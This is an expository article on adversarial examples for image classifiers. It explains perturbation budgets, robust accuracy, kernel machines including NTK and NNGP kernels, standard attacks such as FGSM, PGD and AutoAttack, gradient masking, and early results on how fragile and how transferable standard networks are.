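# Adversarial robustness of standard neural networks and of kernel machines

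## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and kernel machines

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a familiar example, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a car but mislabels an altered copy, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Standard training fits a model to unmodified data with no defence against attack, and networks trained this way are very prone to such errors.

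Kernel machines are an older family of predictors that compare a new input with the training examples. They make a useful comparison because, under suitable conditions, a neural network with infinitely wide layers becomes a kernel machine. Researchers disagree on whether kernel machines withstand attack better than networks do. Kernels derived from wide networks have had close to zero accuracy under attack, but Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that two classical kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, lose accuracy more slowly under attack than standard networks do.

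### Budgets and the two accuracies

A classifier takes an input x, here an image represented as a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each of C classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels in size, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour images in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels in size with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

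The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers, and hands the classifier x + δ. Without some limit on δ the exercise would be pointless, since the attacker could simply swap a cat for a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attach to each input a set of allowed perturbations, which should contain only changes that leave the image looking much the same, and judge a model by its loss on the worst member of that set. In most work the set consists of every δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Two measures dominate:

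- the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δⱼ|;
- the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ δⱼ²).

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight of the original brightness steps. With ε = 0.3, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The larger budget is defensible on MNIST because the digits are nearly black and white. Ink at 1 can fall only to 0.7 and background at 0 can rise only to 0.3, so the digit remains legible.

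An attack budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. A common ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, less than a third of that, but it would allow a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. A robustness figure therefore needs to include both the norm and ε.

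Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no change within the budget makes the model get wrong. In symbols, a test input x with true label y counts towards robust accuracy only if

argmax f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An input that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, because δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never increases as ε grows.

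Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the definition covers every δ. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, that exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack, which is a search for a harmful δ, and count the inputs on which it fails. This gives an upper bound, because a better search might have succeeded. Methods that prove no harmful δ exists give lower bounds, which are often much too low. Nearly every robust accuracy reported in this literature is an upper bound.

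The leaderboard's standard budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet's larger images. Croce and colleagues want budgets small enough that every image within them keeps its true label. They also concede that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the everyday sense, since a rotated or recoloured image can lie far outside the budget and still show the same thing.

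### Kernel machines

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. It must equal the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) for some map Φ from inputs into a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008, *Kernel methods in machine learning*). One can then run a linear method in the feature space by computing only the similarities k(x, x′).

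Their introductory example has two classes. Average the training points of each class in feature space, and give a new input the label of the nearer average. Written in terms of k, the rule takes the new input's mean similarity to the positive examples, subtracts its mean similarity to the negative ones, adds a constant and looks at the sign. Within a class, every training point has the same weight. A kernel machine lets the weights differ:

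f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the n training inputs, and αᵢ is the weight of the i-th input (a list of C weights when there are C classes). The prediction is linear in the weights, which makes fitting easy, but it is generally not linear in x, so finding the worst δ is a non-convex problem, as it is for a neural network.

The two classical kernels depend only on the Euclidean distance between the inputs. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) and the Laplacian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ). The length scale σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A short length scale limits each training point's effect on predictions to its own neighbourhood, while a long one lets distant training points affect predictions too and makes each similarity change slowly as x moves.

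Kernel ridge regression is the simplest way to choose the weights. Write each label as a row with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, stack the rows into a matrix Y, and let K be the n × n matrix of similarities among the training inputs. The weights solve (K + λI)α = Y, where I is the identity matrix, so that

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹Y,

with k(x, X) standing for the row of similarities between x and all the training inputs. There is no training loop, only a system of linear equations.

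λ is the ridge penalty. At λ = 0, provided K is invertible, the model interpolates, meaning it fits the training labels exactly. Raising λ loosens the fit. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, the model reproduces a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels' component, so broad patterns with large eigenvalues are reproduced almost fully, while fine detail with small eigenvalues shrinks towards zero.

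The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k contains all weighted sums of similarities to chosen points, together with the limits of such sums. Its norm measures how complicated a function is relative to k. For a finite sum f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), the squared norm is ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Kernel ridge regression finds the function in this space that minimises the squared training error plus λ‖f‖². The representer theorem guarantees that the minimiser is a weighted sum over the training points.

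The norm ‖f‖ limits how much an attack can change the model's output. Hofmann and colleagues derive the inequality |f(x)|² ≤ k(x, x)‖f‖², and the same argument bounds the change in output between x and x + δ. For the Gaussian kernel and a small δ, the bound is about ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖₂ / σ. A small norm would therefore guarantee robustness, but a model that fits hard-to-fit labels exactly can have a norm so large that the bound is useless.

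A longer length scale is not necessarily safer, even though σ is in the denominator of the formula. When σ is large, the kernel has nearly the same value for every pair of training inputs, so K is close to singular and an exact fit needs huge weights. Yadav and colleagues found in their experiments that a shorter length scale raised robust accuracy. The ridge penalty had little effect except at high values, where it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

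### Kernels from infinitely wide networks

Two further kernels come out of neural networks themselves, once the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity.

The first describes an untrained network. If all the weights of a fully connected network are drawn at random, with variance inversely proportional to the width, each output is a sum over the units of the last hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, that sum approaches a Gaussian as the layer widens. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Radford Neal noticed this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. The covariance of the process, which is the average of f(x)f(x′) over the random weights, is called the neural network Gaussian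 process (NNGP) kernel.

The kernel is computed layer by layer, starting with a constant plus a multiple of x · x′. Each further step passes a pair of Gaussian variables, with the covariance from the previous step, through the network's nonlinearity. It then averages the product of the two outputs, rescales that average and adds the constant again. For the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero, the average has a closed form.

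Lee and colleagues used this kernel for Bayesian prediction. Their formula for the mean prediction is the same as kernel ridge regression, with the assumed noise variance in place of λ. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best of these predictors often had higher clean accuracy than simple fully connected networks trained by gradient descent.

The second kernel describes how training moves a network. Let w stand for all the parameters and ∇_w f(x) for the gradient of the output at x with respect to them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

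k(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′).

The NTK k(x, xᵢ) is the factor by which a correction at a training point xᵢ carries over to another input x. If gradient descent takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared error ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the parameters change by −η(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇_w f(xᵢ). To first order, the output at x changes by the dot product of this parameter change with ∇_w f(x), which is −η(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)k(x, xᵢ).

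In an ordinary network the gradients depend on the current parameters, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with suitably scaled weights and a smooth nonlinearity, trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. In the same limit, the NTK at initialisation, which is random in a finite network, converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Training under conditions close to these is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

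With a constant kernel, the course of training under squared loss has an exact solution. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, write it as

f_t(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))Y,

where t is training time. As t grows the exponential dies away and leaves k(x, X)K⁻¹Y, which is kernel ridge regression with the ridge taken to zero. Stopping early does much the same job as a ridge penalty: by time t, training has fitted the fraction 1 − e^(−ημt) of the component with eigenvalue μ, so patterns with large eigenvalues come first.

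Strictly, the formula gives the average output over random initialisations. The output of a single infinitely wide network also includes a random term that depends on its initial weights. This term is zero at the training points but generally nonzero elsewhere.

Real networks have finite width, and the limit describes some better than others. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 on a toy problem. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in the narrower network but had hardly changed in the wider one.

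### What the limit leaves out

If the kernel is constant, the architecture and the initial scale of the weights fix the kernel's measure of similarity between any two images before training starts. Training only determines how much each training image contributes to the prediction. Ordinary networks, unlike kernel machines with a fixed kernel, also do feature learning, which means their hidden layers change during training to respond to patterns that help with the task.

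The loss of feature learning is easy to miss because gradient descent still updates every layer of the infinitely wide network. Jacot and colleagues point out that each hidden unit's activation changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined change still contributes to the output. Their formula for the NTK therefore includes one term for training the last layer, the NNGP kernel, and another for training the layers below, but neither term depends on the labels.

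Practical networks often leave the kernel regime. Tsilivis and Kempe cite experiments in which networks trained with large learning rates did so, and their NTK changed substantially. The Gaussian-process limit also leaves out this change, known as representation learning, and *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) modifies the limit to keep it.

An NTK predictor is useful for studying adversarial examples because it keeps the network's architecture, its training data and the solution that gradient descent would reach, but drops the learned features. If it were much more robust than the network, that would suggest the learned features make the network fragile. A Gaussian or Laplacian kernel would give weaker evidence, because it differs from the network in other ways too. Early evidence suggests the NTK is not more robust: Tsilivis and colleagues fitted the NTK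 of a three-layer fully connected network to MNIST and measured 98.46% clean accuracy but 0.07% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3. If the kernel is as fragile as the network, learned features are not needed to explain the fragility, though they could still add to it in ordinary networks. This result covers only one dataset and a large perturbation budget.

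## How attacks are run and when their results mislead

An attack searches for a harmful δ inside the budget. Accuracy is a poor guide for the search, because a prediction stays correct right up to the point where it flips and so gives no hint of which way to go. Attacks therefore climb a loss L, a number that grows smoothly as the model does worse on the true label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

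The usual loss is the cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, …, z_C into probabilities pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy is −log p_y. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model and can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Close to x, the loss rises by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. Pixel j contributes gⱼδⱼ to that rise, so under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

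x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

If the loss were linear in x, no attack could do better than a single full-size step based on the gradient at x. Real losses are nonlinear, so a full-size step can reach a point where that gradient no longer reliably indicates which direction increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size s and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + s · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾), y)) ).

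The projection Π returns each pixel to the range from xⱼ − ε to xⱼ + ε, and then to the range from 0 to 1. On MNIST, Tsilivis and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.1 with ε = 0.3. A pixel that starts at 0.5 and always moves up reaches 0.8 after three steps. A fourth step would take it to 0.9, and the projection puts it back at 0.8. In the remaining steps, a pixel can still move back the other way if its gradient changes sign. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD steps along g/‖g‖₂ and shortens the total change to length ε if it is longer than that. Many versions start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the search from several random points, since the loss can have many local maxima.

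In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that PGD's result depends heavily on the step size, which stays fixed whether or not the search is making progress. They also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so taking many steps does not by itself make an attack strong.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

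Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run without any tuning, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. This catches models that survive PGD only because of a badly chosen step size.
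- APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss catches models whose cross-entropy has become too flat to climb. It runs once against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, rather than the highest loss within the budget. It uses the gradients of the raw scores, and often works where the gradient of the loss does not.
- Square Attack uses random search and needs only the model's scores. It catches models whose gradients are useless.

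In its basic form the DLR loss is

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes neither the predicted class nor this loss, but it can flatten the cross-entropy completely.

The four attacks can disagree wildly. Croce and Hein measured these robust accuracies (in %) on two CIFAR-10 defences and on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on freshly attacked inputs, a method known as adversarial training:

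| Model | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 defence A, ε = 8/255 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 defence B, ε = 0.031 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

Defence A has no robustness, but the cross-entropy attack alone would have made it look extremely robust. On defence B, FAB fooled the model on none of the correctly classified images, while random search did better than any of the gradient attacks.

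### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a black-box attack that imitates PGD. Uesato and colleagues set it out for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). The attacker tosses a coin for every pixel to get a vector Δ of +1s and −1s, measures the loss at two nearby points, and computes

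ĝ = [L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ)] / (2c) · Δ,

where c is a small number. To first order the fraction equals g · Δ = Σⱼ gⱼΔⱼ. Multiplying by Δᵢ leaves gᵢ plus terms of the form gⱼΔⱼΔᵢ, which average to zero over many coin tosses. Two evaluations therefore give an estimate of all d derivatives at once, though a very noisy one: the error in each coordinate is typically about as large as the length of the whole gradient. The attacker averages over many draws of Δ, takes a step and projects back into the budget as in PGD.

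SPSA works on models that have no usable derivative. Because it compares the loss at points a distance apart, it can follow the overall slope despite fine roughness. But it will have much the same trouble as PGD where the loss is flat or the slope leads to a poor local maximum.

### Which number to report

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so low results are much more reliable than high ones. Tsilivis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 0.07% for the neural tangent kernel on MNIST, which a stronger attack could lower by at most 0.07 percentage points. A high figure for some other kernel machine might be high only because the attack was weak.

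Robust accuracy is often much lower under a strong attack than under a decent one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method had an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose defences don't use randomness, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

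Every attack overestimates robust accuracy, so the lowest result is the closest to the truth. It is better still to count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. For defence B, this lowers the measured accuracy from 20.44%, the result of the strongest single attack, to 18.50%. In their white-box tests of kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues took the lower of the overall accuracies under PGD and under APGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is stricter than using either attack alone, but they did not run the other three parts of AutoAttack.

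### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for finding a harmful δ. The attack then fails even though such a δ exists, so the model looks more robust than it is.

Saturated outputs are a common cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and all the terms are small. Rounding can then make them exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to 1 once the true class leads by a score of about 17, which removes the first term and distorts the gradient's direction. At a lead of about 104, the other probabilities round to 0 too, leaving PGD with a gradient of zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant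 made PGD effective again without changing any predictions.

Gradients can vanish even in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers in the standard way to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned US ballots. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. In one test on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, a 20-layer convolutional network had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000. For their convolutional networks, measured robust accuracy stayed above zero even with an unlimited budget, whereas a properly run attack would have reduced it to zero. They solved the problem by switching to a modified DLR loss, since the standard version uses the third-largest class score and their task had only two classes. Tsilivis and colleagues had earlier found vanishing gradients in models trained on data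 they had optimised for robustness.

Most of the older cases involved defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six completely and one partially. They sorted the causes into three groups:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. One replaced each pixel value with a string of 0s and 1s, and its designers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as it was but used a smooth stand-in for that step when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.
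- Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run says little about the next. One defence switched off units at random. Averaging the gradient over ten runs was enough to bring its accuracy to 0% at the same budget.
- A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations, along which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. One of these claimed 46% and kept 9%.

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. It kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

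### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of which should be impossible if the gradient attack is working well:

- a single step, as in FGSM, does more damage than many steps;
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
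- a larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Tests with large budgets are easy to run, and their results are hard to dispute. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. A higher measured accuracy means the attack is faulty. As an example of current practice, the 2026 paper *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* checks that accuracy keeps falling as PGD goes from 1 to 200 steps and as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255.

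Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these five symptoms as enough to rule out gradient obfuscation, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases. *DRIFT* (2025) uses two more direct checks. It measures the length of the gradient to make sure that it has neither vanished nor exploded, and it compares the computed gradient with the slope measured between two nearby points to make sure that it is correct. Neither check can show that the gradient will help an attack find adversarial examples.

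An attack can also fail with good gradients if it optimizes the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives each class a second "dummy" output and counts a prediction of either output as a prediction of that class. AutoAttack tries to push the true class below some other output, and the easiest one to raise is the true class's dummy, which leaves the answer correct. AutoAttack measured the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 58.61%, but an attack that pushed down both outputs reduced it to 29.52%. Partly because of such cases, RobustBench lists each model's best known robust accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes.

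### The same attacks on a kernel machine

White-box attacks need only the gradient of the model's scores with respect to the input. For a kernel machine f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the weights αᵢ and the training points xᵢ are fixed once training ends, so

∇ₓf(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓk(x, xᵢ).

Each of the C classes has one such sum, and the cross-entropy gradient formula combines them exactly as it does for a network. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack then run unchanged. The neural tangent kernel fits the same formula, and Tsilivis and colleagues attacked it with ordinary PGD.

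For the Gaussian kernel the gradient is

∇ₓk(x, xᵢ) = ((xᵢ − x) / σ²) · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

It points from x towards the training point, so moving that way raises the scores on which xᵢ has a positive weight. Its length is (r/σ²)·exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance to the training point. This is zero at r = 0, largest at r = σ, and falls extremely fast after that. For a training point at distance 5:

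| Length scale σ | Similarity k | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 3.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.25 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸⁵ |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so at σ = 0.25 the computed gradient is zero and the attack stops. This extreme case is easy to notice because, if no training point is closer, all the model's scores are also zero and its clean accuracy collapses.

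At σ = 0.5 the gradient is tiny but usable, because PGD keeps only its sign or, for ℓ2, its direction. But that direction can be poor. For example, two training points with equal weights might lie in perpendicular directions from x, one of the correct class at distance 5 and one of another class at distance 6. The model changes its answer once x is closer to the second point, and the shortest change that does this has length 0.70. At σ = 4 both points contribute to the gradient, and a straight move along it succeeds after 0.71. At σ = 0.5 the second point contributes about three billion times less than the first, so the gradient points directly away from the first point and a straight move along it must cover 1.1. PGD can correct the direction on later steps, but only slowly while the second point contributes so little.

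Saturation, by contrast, is unlikely to interfere with attacks on kernel ridge regression. This method fits scores of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so with ten classes, even a perfect fit gives the right class a softmax probability of only about 0.23. Kernel logistic regression, which trains on the cross-entropy, has no such limit on its scores.

Yadav and colleagues think their attacks are unlikely to overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, because the loss surface should be smooth. They also ran SPSA and found no general sign of gradient masking, except in random-feature approximations of the Laplacian kernel. The smoothness argument is convincing for long length scales but weaker for short ones, where they measured higher robust accuracy. There, PGD, APGD and SPSA could all start in the same poor direction, because they follow the slope of the same cross-entropy loss.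 Square Attack, which does not follow a slope, would be a more independent check.

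## What attacks do to networks trained in the standard way

At the usual budgets, a strong attack reduces the accuracy of a standard image classifier to about zero. Researchers took several years to establish this, partly because the first attacks were weak and partly because many early studies looked for the smallest change that would fool the model on each image and reported its average size instead of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest fooling change is larger than ε.

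### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change in ℓ2 norm that would produce that label. In practice, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label flipped. The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied.

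"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) measures the size of a change as its root mean square per pixel. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had 98.36% clean accuracy on test images. An average change of 0.058 per pixel, an ℓ2 length of about 1.6 for a 784-pixel image, brought its accuracy on the training images to zero. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps. Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

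Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets that random sampling almost never finds but that occur near almost every image. They also noted that many kernel methods assume very similar inputs get similar outputs, and concluded that deep networks violate this assumption. But depth could not be the whole explanation, because a linear classifier in the same experiments needed an average change of only 0.062 to be fooled.

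Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and measured errors at a fixed ℓ∞ budget. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the accuracy of a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, fell from about 99% on clean images to 10.6%. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had 12.85% accuracy at ε = 0.1. They had rescaled the pixel values, so this budget isn't comparable with 8/255.

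Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether combining several networks would average out the errors. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks classified 8.9% of adversarial images correctly when they attacked the whole ensemble, and 12.1% when they attacked only one member. When they moved an image further along the attack direction, the wrong answer stayed the same over a wide range of perturbation sizes ε. Adversarial examples therefore seemed to fill broad regions rather than small pockets, which they attributed to networks behaving almost linearly.

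A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to the distance from a stored point much as a Gaussian kernel does, did better in these experiments. It kept 44.6% accuracy at the same budget, and its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. This is an early hint that distance-based models may be less fragile, but the evidence is weak because FGSM was the only attack used.

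Single-step attacks can give misleading results on ImageNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which FGSM, a single-step attack, caused a top-1 error rate (counting only the model's first choice) of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. The model still classified about a third of the images correctly, and increasing the budget sixteenfold made hardly any difference, which is a sign of a failing attack.

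### Smaller changes and stronger attacks

By 2016 some researchers were optimistic about defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Early tests suggested that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on both distilled and standard networks.

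Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c · max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, 0 ),

where t is the wrong class the attacker wants and the z's are the model's raw scores. The second term is positive until class t has the highest score, and then it vanishes, leaving only the size of the change to reduce. A binary search finds a suitable c. Working with raw scores avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax. For ℓ∞, where only the largest entry of δ would affect the norm, they instead penalised every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold step by step.

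The average ℓ∞ change that their attack needed on standard networks was well below the budgets now in common use:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| ImageNet | 96% (top-5) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.016 |

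The ImageNet model was Inception v3, a convolutional network. Under top-5 accuracy, an answer is correct if the true class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. An average change of 0.004 is about one brightness step. Measured in the ℓ2 norm, the average change for the easiest wrong class was 1.36 on MNIST, 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on ImageNet.

The average change needed to fool a network sets an upper limit on its robust accuracy. If a share p of the images needed a change larger than ε, the average would be larger than pε, so p is at most the average divided by ε. For the CIFAR-10 network, this limit is 0.0092/0.031, or about 30%. The true robust accuracy could be far lower.

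Most of the ℓ∞ gain over FGSM came from taking many steps. A simple repeated gradient-sign attack, closely related to PGD, also succeeded on every image. For the easiest wrong class, it needed an average change of 0.14 on MNIST and 0.0078 on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed slightly more. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen class, FGSM succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images.

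A standard convolutional network for MNIST fell from 99.2% accuracy on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues then tested whether PGD might be missing much worse examples by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, typically in directions almost at right angles to one another, but with very similar losses, so the starting point made little difference to the loss.

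*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). This has held up fairly well for the paper's own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The paper reported 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, and the late-2020 version of the public leaderboard RobustBench lists the same method at 44.04%. The conjecture does not hold for models with masked gradients.

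### Examples that fool more than one model

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. An attacker without any access to the target can therefore train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the target.

In the first careful test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three fully connected networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half but had different layer sizes, and network C had the same layers as A but learned from the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of clean test images. Szegedy's team then altered the test images just enough to fool A every time, and gave those images to B and C. In a second round, they kept the direction of each change but enlarged it to 0.1 per pixel.

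| Change to the test images | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (average 0.062 per pixel) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 per pixel | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same direction, lengthened to 0.1 per pixel | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change moves an image just past A's decision boundary, and the boundaries of B and C are in slightly different places. A somewhat longer change in the same direction crosses B's boundary almost every time and C's almost half the time, even though A and C shared no training images. Much of the fragility must therefore come from something the networks share, such as the task or the way they learn it, rather than from chance features of one training run. Transfer from C to A was weaker, with lengthened examples made for C fooling A only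 27% of the time.

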